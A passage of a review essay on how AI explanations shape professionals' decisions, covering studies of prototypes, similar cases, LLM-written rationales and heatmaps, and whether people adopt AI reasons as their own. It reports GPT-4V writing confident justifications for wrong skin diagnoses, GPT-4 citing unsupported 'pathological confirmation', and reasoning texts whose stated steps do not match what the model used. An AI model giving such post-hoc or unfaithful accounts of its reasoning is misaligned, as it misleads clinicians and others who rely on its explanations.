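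Prototypes have had less success. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head, so judging age by eye was unfamiliar. Participants estimated alone, then with the predictions of an adapted ProtoPNet, and then with its prototypes as well.

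The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions and to 14.3 with the prototypes. Only the improvement with the predictions was statistically clear. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by copying its predictions.

Prototypes did not significantly change how far participants moved towards the model's estimate on average, but individual results varied widely. With the prototypes, two people's errors fell by about seven days, while two others' rose by more than four. One participant said the explanations had improved their trust and understanding. Another found that the boxes and heatmaps were often unrelated to the image. Liu and colleagues worried about this mismatch, and it arose here even though the prototypes were part of the model's computation.

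Participants also became slightly more confident with the prototypes, perhaps only because they were seeing the images for the third time. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of six clinicians in which prototypes combined with scores for individual features raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

Two other studies with doctors add little on this point because neither isolates the effect of similar cases. The intensive-care doctors in the simulated ward saw influential training cases only alongside three other explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, which found experienced physicians more resilient to wrong advice than lay people, but across a mix of formats.

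### Who draws the conclusion

The best argument for showing cases is that they leave the inference to the professional. A paragraph about insomnia and weight loss already contains a conclusion. If the psychiatrist is shown patient B instead, she has to decide whether B resembles the person in front of her, which she can do with ordinary clinical knowledge. She might notice that B was thirty years younger, or had never taken an antidepressant before. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that this active comparison is why example-based methods look promising against automation bias.

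Yet cases can persuade by looking like precedents. *Cases Are King*, a user study of systems that explain decisions with past cases, found that the similarity of the case affected how convincing the explanation seemed to people and how much they trusted it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of clinicians making treatment decisions with AI, one clinician settled on diuretics because the suggestion seemed to rest on "data from 100 patients". Clinicians often chose the treatment that the display showed was more common, although some rejected the consensus because they thought their peers intervened too readily.

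The value of a precedent also depends on how reliable its outcome is. *Mind the gap*, a review of image search in radiology, warns that even a very similar scan can mislead if nobody has reliably confirmed the diagnosis.

A simulation by Liu and colleagues shows how much the choice of examples can affect a decision. A simulated user classified invented insects by choosing whichever of two examples looked more similar. In one version, the user compared only tail length and texture, which were irrelevant to the correct answer. When shown the nearest example from each class, it was right 75.9% of the time. When shown the nearest example from the predicted class and the furthest from the other class, it was right every time, although it never saw the prediction.

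The program was right only because the model was. If the model had been wrong, the same way of selecting cases would have led the program to a wrong prediction just as easily. A psychiatrist is much harder to steer than a program that matches tails, but she can't take account of cases she doesn't see either. If she were shown only B, D, F, G and H, she would conclude for herself that patients like hers do well on mirtazapine, and she could write that in the notes without ever learning about A, C and E.

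## Written rationales from language models

A written rationale gives the psychiatrist a conclusion, whereas similar cases leave her to reach her own. Such rationales made the medical students in Wuhan more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and raised compliance among the evaluators at MIT Solve. Three further experiments, all in medicine, seem to have conflicting results. One found that written rationales cause overreliance among doctors and medical students, another that they mislead lay people but not doctors, and the third that they help radiologists. All three measured what people decided, but not whether they came to treat the AI's reason as their own.

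### Reasons written after the answer

The simplest way to get a written rationale is to settle on an answer and then ask a language model to explain it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this for photographs of skin conditions in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They used an image classifier to choose the diagnosis. They then gave the photograph and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, and asked it to explain the reason for the diagnosis in short bullet points.

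GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's calculations, so it could not report how the classifier had reached its answer. Its instructions were also to list only criteria it was certain of, which gave it nowhere to express doubts about the diagnosis. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V wrote a justification for the wrong diagnosis.

In one example, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The rationale included the observation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but unusual moles can have it too. Xu and colleagues found that the rationales rarely included invented features and more often included ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

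The alternative is to have the model write out its steps before the answer. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it, so steps written before the answer can affect it, but reasons written after it can't. The model may still use information it never writes down, or write steps that make no difference to the answer.

Labeling an explanation "step by step" doesn't guarantee that the reasoning comes before the answer. In the experiment with radiologists, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the researchers asked GPT-4 to diagnose each patient and explain step by step. In their published example, GPT-4 names a melanoma of the eye in its first sentence and then lists the supporting findings.

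One of those findings, headed "Pathological Confirmation", is that surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis. The case description includes no result from that tissue, so the finding doesn't confirm the diagnosis of melanoma of the eye, although that diagnosis was correct.

### Which steps mattered

Researchers can find out whether a model uses a step by deleting it and seeing what changes. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tried this with two models that write out their reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on simple maths problems. They removed one sentence from the reasoning, kept the others, and had the model write a later sentence again. If q is the problem and s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the sentences so far, then the next sentence depends on an earlier sentence s when

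M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) ≠ M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ without s).

M is the sentence the model writes next, and ≠ means that the two versions differ in meaning, not just in wording. The models always produced the most likely next word, so random variation could not cause a difference.

Levy and colleagues then tested whether readers could spot these dependencies. They recruited 80 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and gave each 50 questions. In each question, four earlier sentences were marked, and participants had to pick the one whose removal had changed a later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even when at least half chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time. People with more education or more experience of AI did no better.

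In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. At one point the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." This step depended on an earlier sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model went on to discuss what it should work out first. A reader would naturally think the step depended on a different sentence, which restates the problem, including the 60 metres. But deleting that one made no difference, presumably because the model could still find the figure in the problem itself.

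This example also suggests why the low score is less alarming than it sounds. The deletion changed the next sentence, but the model probably still reached the right total of 540 metres. The test also counts a step as irrelevant if the same information appears elsewhere, even if the model used that step. So people can fail this test and still follow the calculation correctly, though they can't tell from the text which parts the model needed.

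Rationales therefore share a limit of the bar charts. If the psychiatrist wants to disregard the weight loss, she can't tell from the text whether the software would still recommend mirtazapine. To find out, she would have to remove the weight loss from the patient's record and run the software again.

She could still use the rationale as a list of claims to check. The three experiments address more directly whether clinicians do this well enough to catch wrong advice.

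### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

Participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers told them that each display came from a different AI, although the same model had made all the predictions. The written explanations came from a generator trained on sentences from real radiology reports. Like GPT-4V in the skin experiment, it received the predicted finding before writing the explanation.

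Three radiologists rated how correct each explanation was, separately from whether the advice was right. For example, an explanation might accurately describe a cloudy patch at the base of the left lung even though the AI wrongly attributes the patch to pneumonia.

Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ detectably between the four displays. When the advice was wrong, though, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. Text was most harmful when it was comparatively correct but the advice was wrong, making participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

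However, when the advice was right but the explanation was comparatively poor, participants did 6.6 points better with text than with a heatmap. Errors in a heatmap seem to have put them off good advice more than errors in text did. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and an average of 63.8% of the time with the other displays.

A difference of 3.5 points is modest, and the larger figures come from subsets of the data and many separate comparisons. But the results are consistent with each other. People agreed with the AI more readily when its explanation was in words, which helped or hurt them depending on whether the AI was right.

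Participants also preferred the text explanations, ranking them best on average and heatmaps worst. They thought the AI with heatmaps was about 17% less accurate than the AI with text. They took 42.8 seconds per X-ray with text and 36.0 seconds with no explanation, so rushing doesn't explain why they agreed with the text. The extra time doesn't show that they checked more, because some of it was spent reading.

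The combination of text and heatmap did best when correct advice came with a correct explanation or wrong advice came with a poor one. In those cases, participants were 7.1 points more accurate with both than with text alone. This may be because readers can check the text and heatmap against each other. If the text describes the base of the lung and the heatmap highlights the shoulder, a doctor can see that something is wrong.

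### Lay people and physicians diagnosing skin conditions

Xu and colleagues tested four displays on two very different groups. Each display showed the classifier's prediction and confidence, either alone or with a heatmap, three similar images that had the predicted diagnosis, or a rationale from GPT-4V. The numbers here come from the December 2025 preprint, not the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

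The 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. On average, participants were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how much each display changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
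| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written rationale | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the rationale added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. The net effect was positive because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If both effects stayed the same size with a worse AI, the rationale would stop helping overall once the AI's accuracy fell below 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%.

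Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was statistically significant by itself (p = .18 and p = .11), but together they were (p = .03). This is decent evidence that the rationale made people's accuracy depend more on whether the AI was right.

Poor rationales also persuaded people. Three dermatologists rated the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was rated poor, lay people gained about 11 points more from a rationale than from a heatmap. This matches what Kayser and colleagues found with poor text. MIT IMES reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, rationales also weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy.

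The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses, with the most likely first. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and one of their three was right 16.1% of the time. The AI was right in about 80% of cases. Every display helped, by these amounts in percentage points:

| Display | First diagnosis right | One of three right |
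|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written rationale | +17.7 | +36.9 |

MIT IMES reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but this is true only of their first diagnosis. When all three diagnoses counted, they did slightly better with heatmaps. They did worst with the rationale on both measures. On the first diagnosis, they did 8.1 points worse with the rationale than with the prediction alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better, so the difference could be due to chance.

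When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever display they saw. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls their expertise a firewall. But these physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. Accuracy scores also don't capture cases where a physician accepts wrong advice by replacing her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's, because she scores zero either way.

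If a rationale made ten more physicians in every hundred accept a wrong diagnosis, and those physicians would otherwise have been right 11.5% of the time, accuracy on those cases would fall by only about 1.2 points, too little for this experiment to detect. Among lay people choosing between two options, the same change would lower accuracy by the full ten points, because anyone who rejects a wrong answer must choose the right one.

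The physicians also didn't use much of the AI's good advice. The AI was right in about 80% of cases, but even with its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only about 33%. This means they put the AI's right answer first in at most about four of every ten cases where it had one. Some of their apparent resistance to errors may have been a general reluctance to change their minds.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task. They called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. The share was lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

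This supports the idea that expertise protects people from deferring to AI, but the measure is crude. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI would miss both of two cases 78% of the time (0.885²), and would count as deferential if those were the cases the AI got wrong. Students may have met the definition more often because they knew less, even if they were no more willing to follow the AI.

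The rationale did have one apparent benefit for physicians. With it, the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the AI, and the improvement held when the AI was wrong. Physicians can better judge when to refer a patient if they are more confident when they are right. But the physicians were split among eight versions of the experiment, so the correlation is based on a few dozen people at most.

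### Whether rationales helped radiologists catch errors

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports the most favourable result for written rationales. In its experiment, 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, each read 20 short case descriptions with CT or MRI scans and typed in a diagnosis. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a reason for each, or a single diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale.

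Radiologists who saw the step-by-step rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI. The short answer improved accuracy by 5.0 points and the ranked list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically clear. The researchers conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors.

If so, radiologists with the step-by-step rationale should have accepted fewer wrong diagnoses. This table shows how often each group gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4:

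| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Short answer | Ranked list | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses when shown the step-by-step rationale and between 25% and 31% when shown the short answer, so there is no sign that the rationale made them better at rejecting errors than the short answer did. The rationale appeared to help only when compared with the ranked list, where they accepted between 63% and 80% of wrong diagnoses.

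Whether the explanation was correct also made little difference. With step-by-step rationales, radiologists accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong. In the other two groups, radiologists accepted correct diagnoses less often when the explanation was wrong, but they accepted wrong diagnoses more often, the opposite of what careful checking would produce. These comparisons involve different patients, so the explanations may not have caused any of the differences.

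The better accuracy has a simpler explanation. GPT-4 itself did better when it wrote step by step. It was right in 80% of those cases, compared with 75% for the short answers and 65% for the first diagnosis on the ranked lists. When GPT-4 is right, a radiologist who accepts its diagnosis is right too, so the table shows how much of each group's accuracy came from those cases:

- step by step: at least 0.80 × 90.8 = 72.6 points
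- short answer: at most 0.75 × 90.1 = 67.6 points.

The difference accounts for at least 5.0 of the 7.2 points by which step-by-step rationales outperformed short answers. Most of the advantage therefore came from cases in which GPT-4 was right, partly because there was one more of them. Radiologists who saw the longer rationale might also have been better at finding the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one, but the acceptance figures don't measure that.

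In one of two attempts to remove the effect of GPT-4's accuracy, the researchers used a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right. The step-by-step group's odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times those of the short-answer group. This is the best evidence that the rationale helped, but the adjustment doesn't account for GPT-4 making its errors on different patients in each group. With only four wrong diagnoses in one group and five in the other, a single easy or difficult case could change the result.

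The other analysis compared only cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy was then 94.0% with step-by-step rationales, 95.8% with ranked lists and 89.6% with short answers, and the rationale had no significant advantage. The researchers reasonably object that this leaves out the cases in which the AI's support made the most difference. The percentages suggest that only about eight cases remained, and GPT-4 was probably right in most of them, so the comparison provides little evidence about catching errors.

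The short answers averaged 63 words and often gave a brief reason, while the step-by-step rationales averaged 189 words. The experiment therefore compares a shorter rationale with a longer one, and can't show what radiologists would have done with a diagnosis alone.

The ranked lists show a risk in another kind of written rationale. The researchers suggest that five named options can make a list look complete, so readers stop thinking of others. That can't be the full explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. Radiologists in this group were given the alternatives, with reasons, and still mostly chose GPT-4's top-ranked diagnosis.

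### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments compared different things. The 12.2-point gain for radiologists is relative to working without AI, so it includes the benefit of the diagnosis as well as the rationale. The skin experiment compared the rationale with a bare prediction. Kayser and colleagues found their clearest differences between text and heatmaps. These results don't contradict each other, since a rationale could be better than no help and still be worse than a heatmap when the advice is wrong.

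Overreliance was also easier to see in some tasks than in others. Kayser's participants and Xu's lay people mostly chose whether to accept or reject one answer, so every wrong answer they accepted lowered their accuracy. Xu's physicians could choose from hundreds of diagnoses and usually picked a wrong one anyway, so accepting a wrong answer often didn't lower their accuracy. The radiologists also typed in their own diagnoses, but the researchers recorded how often these matched GPT-4's, which measures acceptance much better than accuracy does.

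Expertise probably matters too. Orson Xu told MIT IMES that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, while a lay person may use the same explanation to form an opinion. The radiologists fit this description well, since they rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses when they saw a single answer. The primary care physicians fit it less well, because any diagnosis they had in mind was usually wrong.

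Even the radiologists more likely rejected errors because they recognised that a diagnosis didn't fit the scan than because they examined the reasons for it. They rejected about as many errors with 63 words of text as with 189, and a wrong explanation did not make them more suspicious of a wrong diagnosis. The intensive-care doctors similarly rejected doses that were far from their own. The psychiatrist would be less able to spot an error this way. Several antidepressants may be reasonable for her patient, so the wrong one is unlikely to look wrong before she reads the argument for it.

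## Whether people take the machine's reasons for their own

If the software's reason has become the psychiatrist's own, she might use it for her next patient when the software is off, remember it as her idea, or give it to a colleague as hers. Researchers have studied versions of all three, but mostly with students and people recruited online. The main exception is an experiment with German real-estate experts.

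### Reasons that outlast the advice

People who endorse an AI's reason can be expected to keep using it when the AI is gone. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested this in two experiments.

In one experiment, 607 lay people played investors. Each investor saw ten traits of a borrower, such as competitiveness, patience and agreeableness, and decided whether to lend. The investor's money doubled if the borrower repaid and was lost otherwise. Participants made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's predictions, and then ten more alone about the first ten borrowers. In the middle stage, some participants also saw a bar for each trait, showing how much that trait had contributed to the prediction. Participants weren't told along the way whether their decisions had been right.

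Only participants who saw the bars as well as the predictions significantly changed how they weighed the traits afterwards. The AI relied most on competitiveness, which counted against a borrower, and patience, which counted in the borrower's favour. In the final stage, with no AI on the screen, the explanations had raised the weight participants put on competitiveness by about 149% and on patience by about 59%.

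Participants had relied most on agreeableness at the start, although it made almost no difference to the AI's predictions. They gave it about 45% less weight while the bars were on the screen, but returned to their old view once the bars were gone. They seem to have gone along with the AI without being convinced. On competitiveness and patience, by contrast, the bars matched what participants already thought, and they came to believe it more strongly.

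The explanations also made people less likely to follow the AI's predictions. When the AI predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, participants who saw the explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for participants who saw only the prediction. The prediction already included competitiveness as a factor against repayment. Participants accepted this factor as a reason and used it to reject the prediction, which made their decisions worse. In the final stage, participants who had seen explanations were right 56.5% of the time and the others 62.7%, although both groups had started at about 60%.

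For the other experiment, Bauer and colleagues recruited 153 real-estate experts through a German trade association to estimate asking prices for apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. The apartments differed only in city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. The experts first used sliders to show how many euros per square metre each feature added or took away. They then priced eight apartments without help, with an AI's price prediction, or with a prediction and SHAP values in euros. Finally, everyone used the sliders again without the AI.

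Experts who had seen explanations changed their slider values by an average of €299, compared with about €165 for those who had seen only predictions and €166 for those who had received no help. The researchers also estimated how much weight the experts gave to the explanations, a measure similar to the weight of advice that Panigutti and colleagues calculated. Seeing explanations raised this weight by about 25 percentage points. For example, if an expert thinks a balcony adds €200 per square metre and the figure in the explanation is €600, a weight of 0.25 would move her estimate to €300.

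The explanations influenced experts about 50% more when they agreed with the expert on whether a feature raised or lowered the price. This difference was clear only for beliefs that experts held confidently. Bauer and colleagues interpret it as confirmation bias. That may be right, but someone weighing the evidence carefully could show the same pattern, because an expert who is sure that balconies raise prices has grounds to doubt a model that implies the opposite.

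The experts then priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. These were their average estimates per square metre:

| Green vote in the district | No help | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| High | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

In Frankfurt and Cologne, the explanations had shown that a low Green vote took about €613 off the price and a high one added about €652. The experts applied this pattern to Chemnitz, where Bauer and colleagues say it doesn't exist. The gaps in the table are larger than any effect the explanations had shown, even though apartments in Chemnitz are much cheaper. But each expert priced only one apartment there, and only about 60 experts had seen explanations, so the size of the gaps is very uncertain. The difference for districts with a high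 Green vote was only marginally significant. Compared with actual prices, the experts who had seen explanations were not detectably less accurate than the others.

This is good evidence that professionals can take on an AI's reasons. The experts earned more for better estimates, so they had little incentive to repeat a figure they didn't believe. The experiment doesn't show how long the new beliefs lasted, because the experts used the sliders again soon after seeing the explanations. The researchers also didn't ask the experts whether they thought of the new beliefs as their own.

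### Knowledge that only the person has

An AI's reasons might also lead people to neglect information that they have and the AI lacks. For example, the psychiatrist's patient may have mentioned the diet in conversation without anyone entering it in the chart.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 online participants who played hiring managers. Participants saw ten past hiring decisions, then judged 40 candidates. For each one, they decided alone, saw a language model's recommendation, and decided again. Some saw only the recommendation, and others also saw a brief or extensive version of the model's reasoning.

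For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the other two in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
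|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained with the personality rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants agreed with the AI less once they had information it lacked. Agreement fell less among those who saw the AI's reasoning, and their accuracy improved by two to three points less. The length of the reasoning made little difference.

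"Crowds out" is a strong description of this result, since even participants who saw the extensive reasoning got more than 80% of the improvement that others got without it. Part of the remaining gap may exist because those participants started out more accurate. Chen and colleagues write that reasoning modestly raised accuracy when people and the AI had the same information, which would have left less room for improvement later.

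The experiment is also only indirect evidence about whether participants endorsed the AI's reasons. They may have adopted those reasons, or they may just have thought that an AI that reasons at length is probably right. To find out, researchers could add a final round without the AI, as Bauer and colleagues did, and see whether participants who had read its reasoning still gave too little weight to personality.

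### Remembering where an idea came from

According to the main theory of source memory, people infer where a memory came from using what they can recall, such as how a text looked, where they were, or the effort of thinking something up, rather than reading it off a stored label. When those clues are weak, people rely on how familiar or easy the idea feels. A reason from the software may therefore feel like the psychiatrist's own, especially if she put it into words herself.

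The memory test by Zindulka and colleagues bears on this, although its participants were not making professional judgments. They had suggested solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, sometimes with a chatbot. This table shows how often they correctly identified each source a week later, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
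|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people used AI for only the idea or only the sentence, their odds of being right about who wrote the sentence fell by about two thirds, from 10.8:1 to about 3.8:1. Their probability of being right fell by only roughly 12 percentage points.

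When the AI had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, participants correctly identified the idea's source only 37.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They therefore claimed most of these AI ideas as their own. A psychiatrist who takes a reason from the screen and writes it up in her own words is in a similar position.

Participants also made the opposite mistake. When the idea was theirs and the AI had written the sentence, they credited the AI with the idea about a third of the time. The test showed them the sentence but not the original idea, and 58% of participants said they had used clues such as writing style. Many probably recognised their own writing and assumed the idea was theirs too. The researchers estimate that participants remembered where an idea came from in only 39% of the cases they recognised, and guessed in the rest.

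The psychiatrist's guess about where a reason came from may matter as much as her memory of it. If she rereads her notes months later and finds the reason in her own words, she has the same misleading clue. She may also feel fairly sure of her guess. Participants who had written up an AI's idea rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100, and were hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

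This kind of confusion also happens without AI, and Zindulka and colleagues cite research in which people unknowingly claimed other people's ideas after brainstorming together. Their own experiment made remembering difficult, because participants produced 40 ideas in a single session. A doctor might remember an unusual patient much better, but she may also see dozens of ordinary ones in a week.

### Noticing the AI's influence at the time

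People might also misjudge the AI's influence while they are still using it. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave 342 undergraduates in China 24 reasoning questions. Some worked alone, some could consult ChatGPT, and some consulted it and then answered questions about their reasons before deciding. After each question, students who had used ChatGPT rated how much it had influenced them. Ren compared these ratings with how often the students' final answers matched ChatGPT's, and reports that those who used it without the reflection questions underestimated its influence.

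The published figures don't support much confidence in this result. ChatGPT was right on 66.3% of the questions in that group. Students matched its answer on 59% of questions and accepted 62.4% of its wrong answers. They therefore matched a wrong answer on about 21% of all questions and a right one on about 38%. They rejected a wrong answer on about another 13%, and could have been right on those too. Their accuracy could then be at most about 51%, but Ren reports 72.4%.

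To measure underestimation, Ren converted both the ratings and the matches into standard scores, which show how far each student is from the average of all the students who used ChatGPT. These scores can show that one group underestimated its reliance more than the other did, but not that students in general underestimated it. Because the two groups were the same size, their average discrepancies should also add up to zero, but the reported averages are −0.22 and −0.02.

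Even with consistent numbers, some of the matches would only reflect prior agreement. Researchers would do better to compare each student's rating with how much AI advice actually changed answers in a randomized experiment, to see whether people notice that change.

### Giving the reason to someone else

Professionals often have to explain their decisions to people who never saw the software's advice. They can present the software's reason as their own even if they don't believe it and remember where it came from. Zindulka and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Draxler and colleagues, in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but didn't name the AI as its author.

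In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) collected the reasons people gave for accepting an AI's suggestions. The 129 participants were students in a university data science course, not professional writers. Each student drafted a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. The researchers had instructed the model to write four sound suggestions and four flawed ones. One flawed suggestion supported the student's hypothesis with an invented or misapplied theory and fictitious references.

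About half the students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the others also had to write a brief justification. Those who wrote justifications accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the other group. Both groups accepted similar shares of the sound suggestions (86% with justifications and 81% without). Having to give a reason seems to have made students more discerning, so it is a possible safeguard.

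The justifications also give some evidence about whether students borrowed the AI's reasons. The students wrote 256 justifications about flawed suggestions, roughly 105 of which they accepted. Tao and colleagues classified only seven justifications as echoing the AI's rationale. All seven concerned advice to put the main hypothesis after a long background section, and they repeated the AI's stated reason, that this would improve the flow or structure. At least 38 acceptances gave no specific reason, just a remark such as "worth adding".

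So these students accepted bad advice without a real reason more often than they repeated the AI's reason for it. The count of seven may be too low, though. Other students relied on general rules, such as the idea that an extra data source makes results more credible. The AI may have given the same reason, so some of these students could have been echoing it too.

The students were also explaining why they had accepted a suggestion that everyone knew came from an AI, which is different from presenting the AI's reason as their own. A closer test would be to have them defend the revised proposal to a reader who hadn't seen the suggestions.

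Students' own reasons weren't always good either. Among the students who rejected the invented theory, 24 wrote that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other objection. Only 14 students mentioned a factual problem with the theory or its references. The others were right to reject it, but they could have accepted an equally fictitious theory that supported their side.

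The randomized trial of a referral chatbot did involve working physicians, but it compared whole notes and didn't trace individual reasons.

### Why people might not notice

Two older lines of research make it plausible that people adopt an AI's reason without realising it. Neither involved AI or professionals at work.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people often can't observe what caused their own judgments. When asked for a reason, they work out what would plausibly have caused the judgment and report that. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The stockings were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

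Suppose the psychiatrist chooses mirtazapine mainly because the software recommended it. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, she may later explain her choice by looking for a plausible cause, and she has already read one on the screen. She could sincerely say that she chose the drug because of the insomnia, even if she would have prescribed whatever the software recommended.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, point out that position may have affected the choice of stockings only indirectly. A shopper who looks at them from left to right, comparing each pair with the one before, may end up thinking that the last pair is slightly better. If she then says she chose it for its quality, she is correctly reporting her reason, though she doesn't know why the quality seemed better. The psychiatrist could similarly be right that insomnia persuaded her, without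 realising that she paid attention to it only because the software mentioned it.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the accuracy of such reports depends on how and when researchers ask for them. People can often say accurately what they are thinking during a task but are less reliable when they explain their behaviour afterwards. On this view, a recording of the psychiatrist thinking aloud would be better evidence of her reasons than an interview the next day.

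The other line of research concerns choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they didn't get what they chose. For *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants pointed to the face they found more attractive, and the experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In some rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph.

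Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned details that appeared only in the swapped photograph. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

Participants in the choice blindness experiment had little at stake in choosing between two strangers' faces, and some may have noticed a swap but been too polite to mention it. A psychiatrist would probably be more likely to notice if someone replaced her prescription. The participants also had to invent their own reasons for the choice they were given, whereas a psychiatrist who receives an AI explanation is given a reason as well. Choice blindness is therefore closer to black-box advice or highlighted features, which leave the professional to supply the argument.

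In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) applied the same trick to reasons. Participants solved logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then judged arguments that supposedly came from other people, but one of these was their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong.

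People may therefore be less critical of a reason because they think it is theirs. If so, a psychiatrist who comes to see the software's argument as her own might stop checking it and miss a flaw she would have found if a colleague had made the same argument. This is an extrapolation, because participants had written the arguments themselves. An AI's reason might still feel unfamiliar enough that people check it more closely.

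### Learning from a reason or borrowing it

People who take the machine's reasons for their own may simply be learning, as they do when they adopt good arguments from other people. A junior doctor who hears from a consultant that mirtazapine helps patients sleep may use that fact for the rest of her career and forget who told her. We would still consider the reason hers. It is hard to see why it would be any less hers if she learned it from software and understood it.

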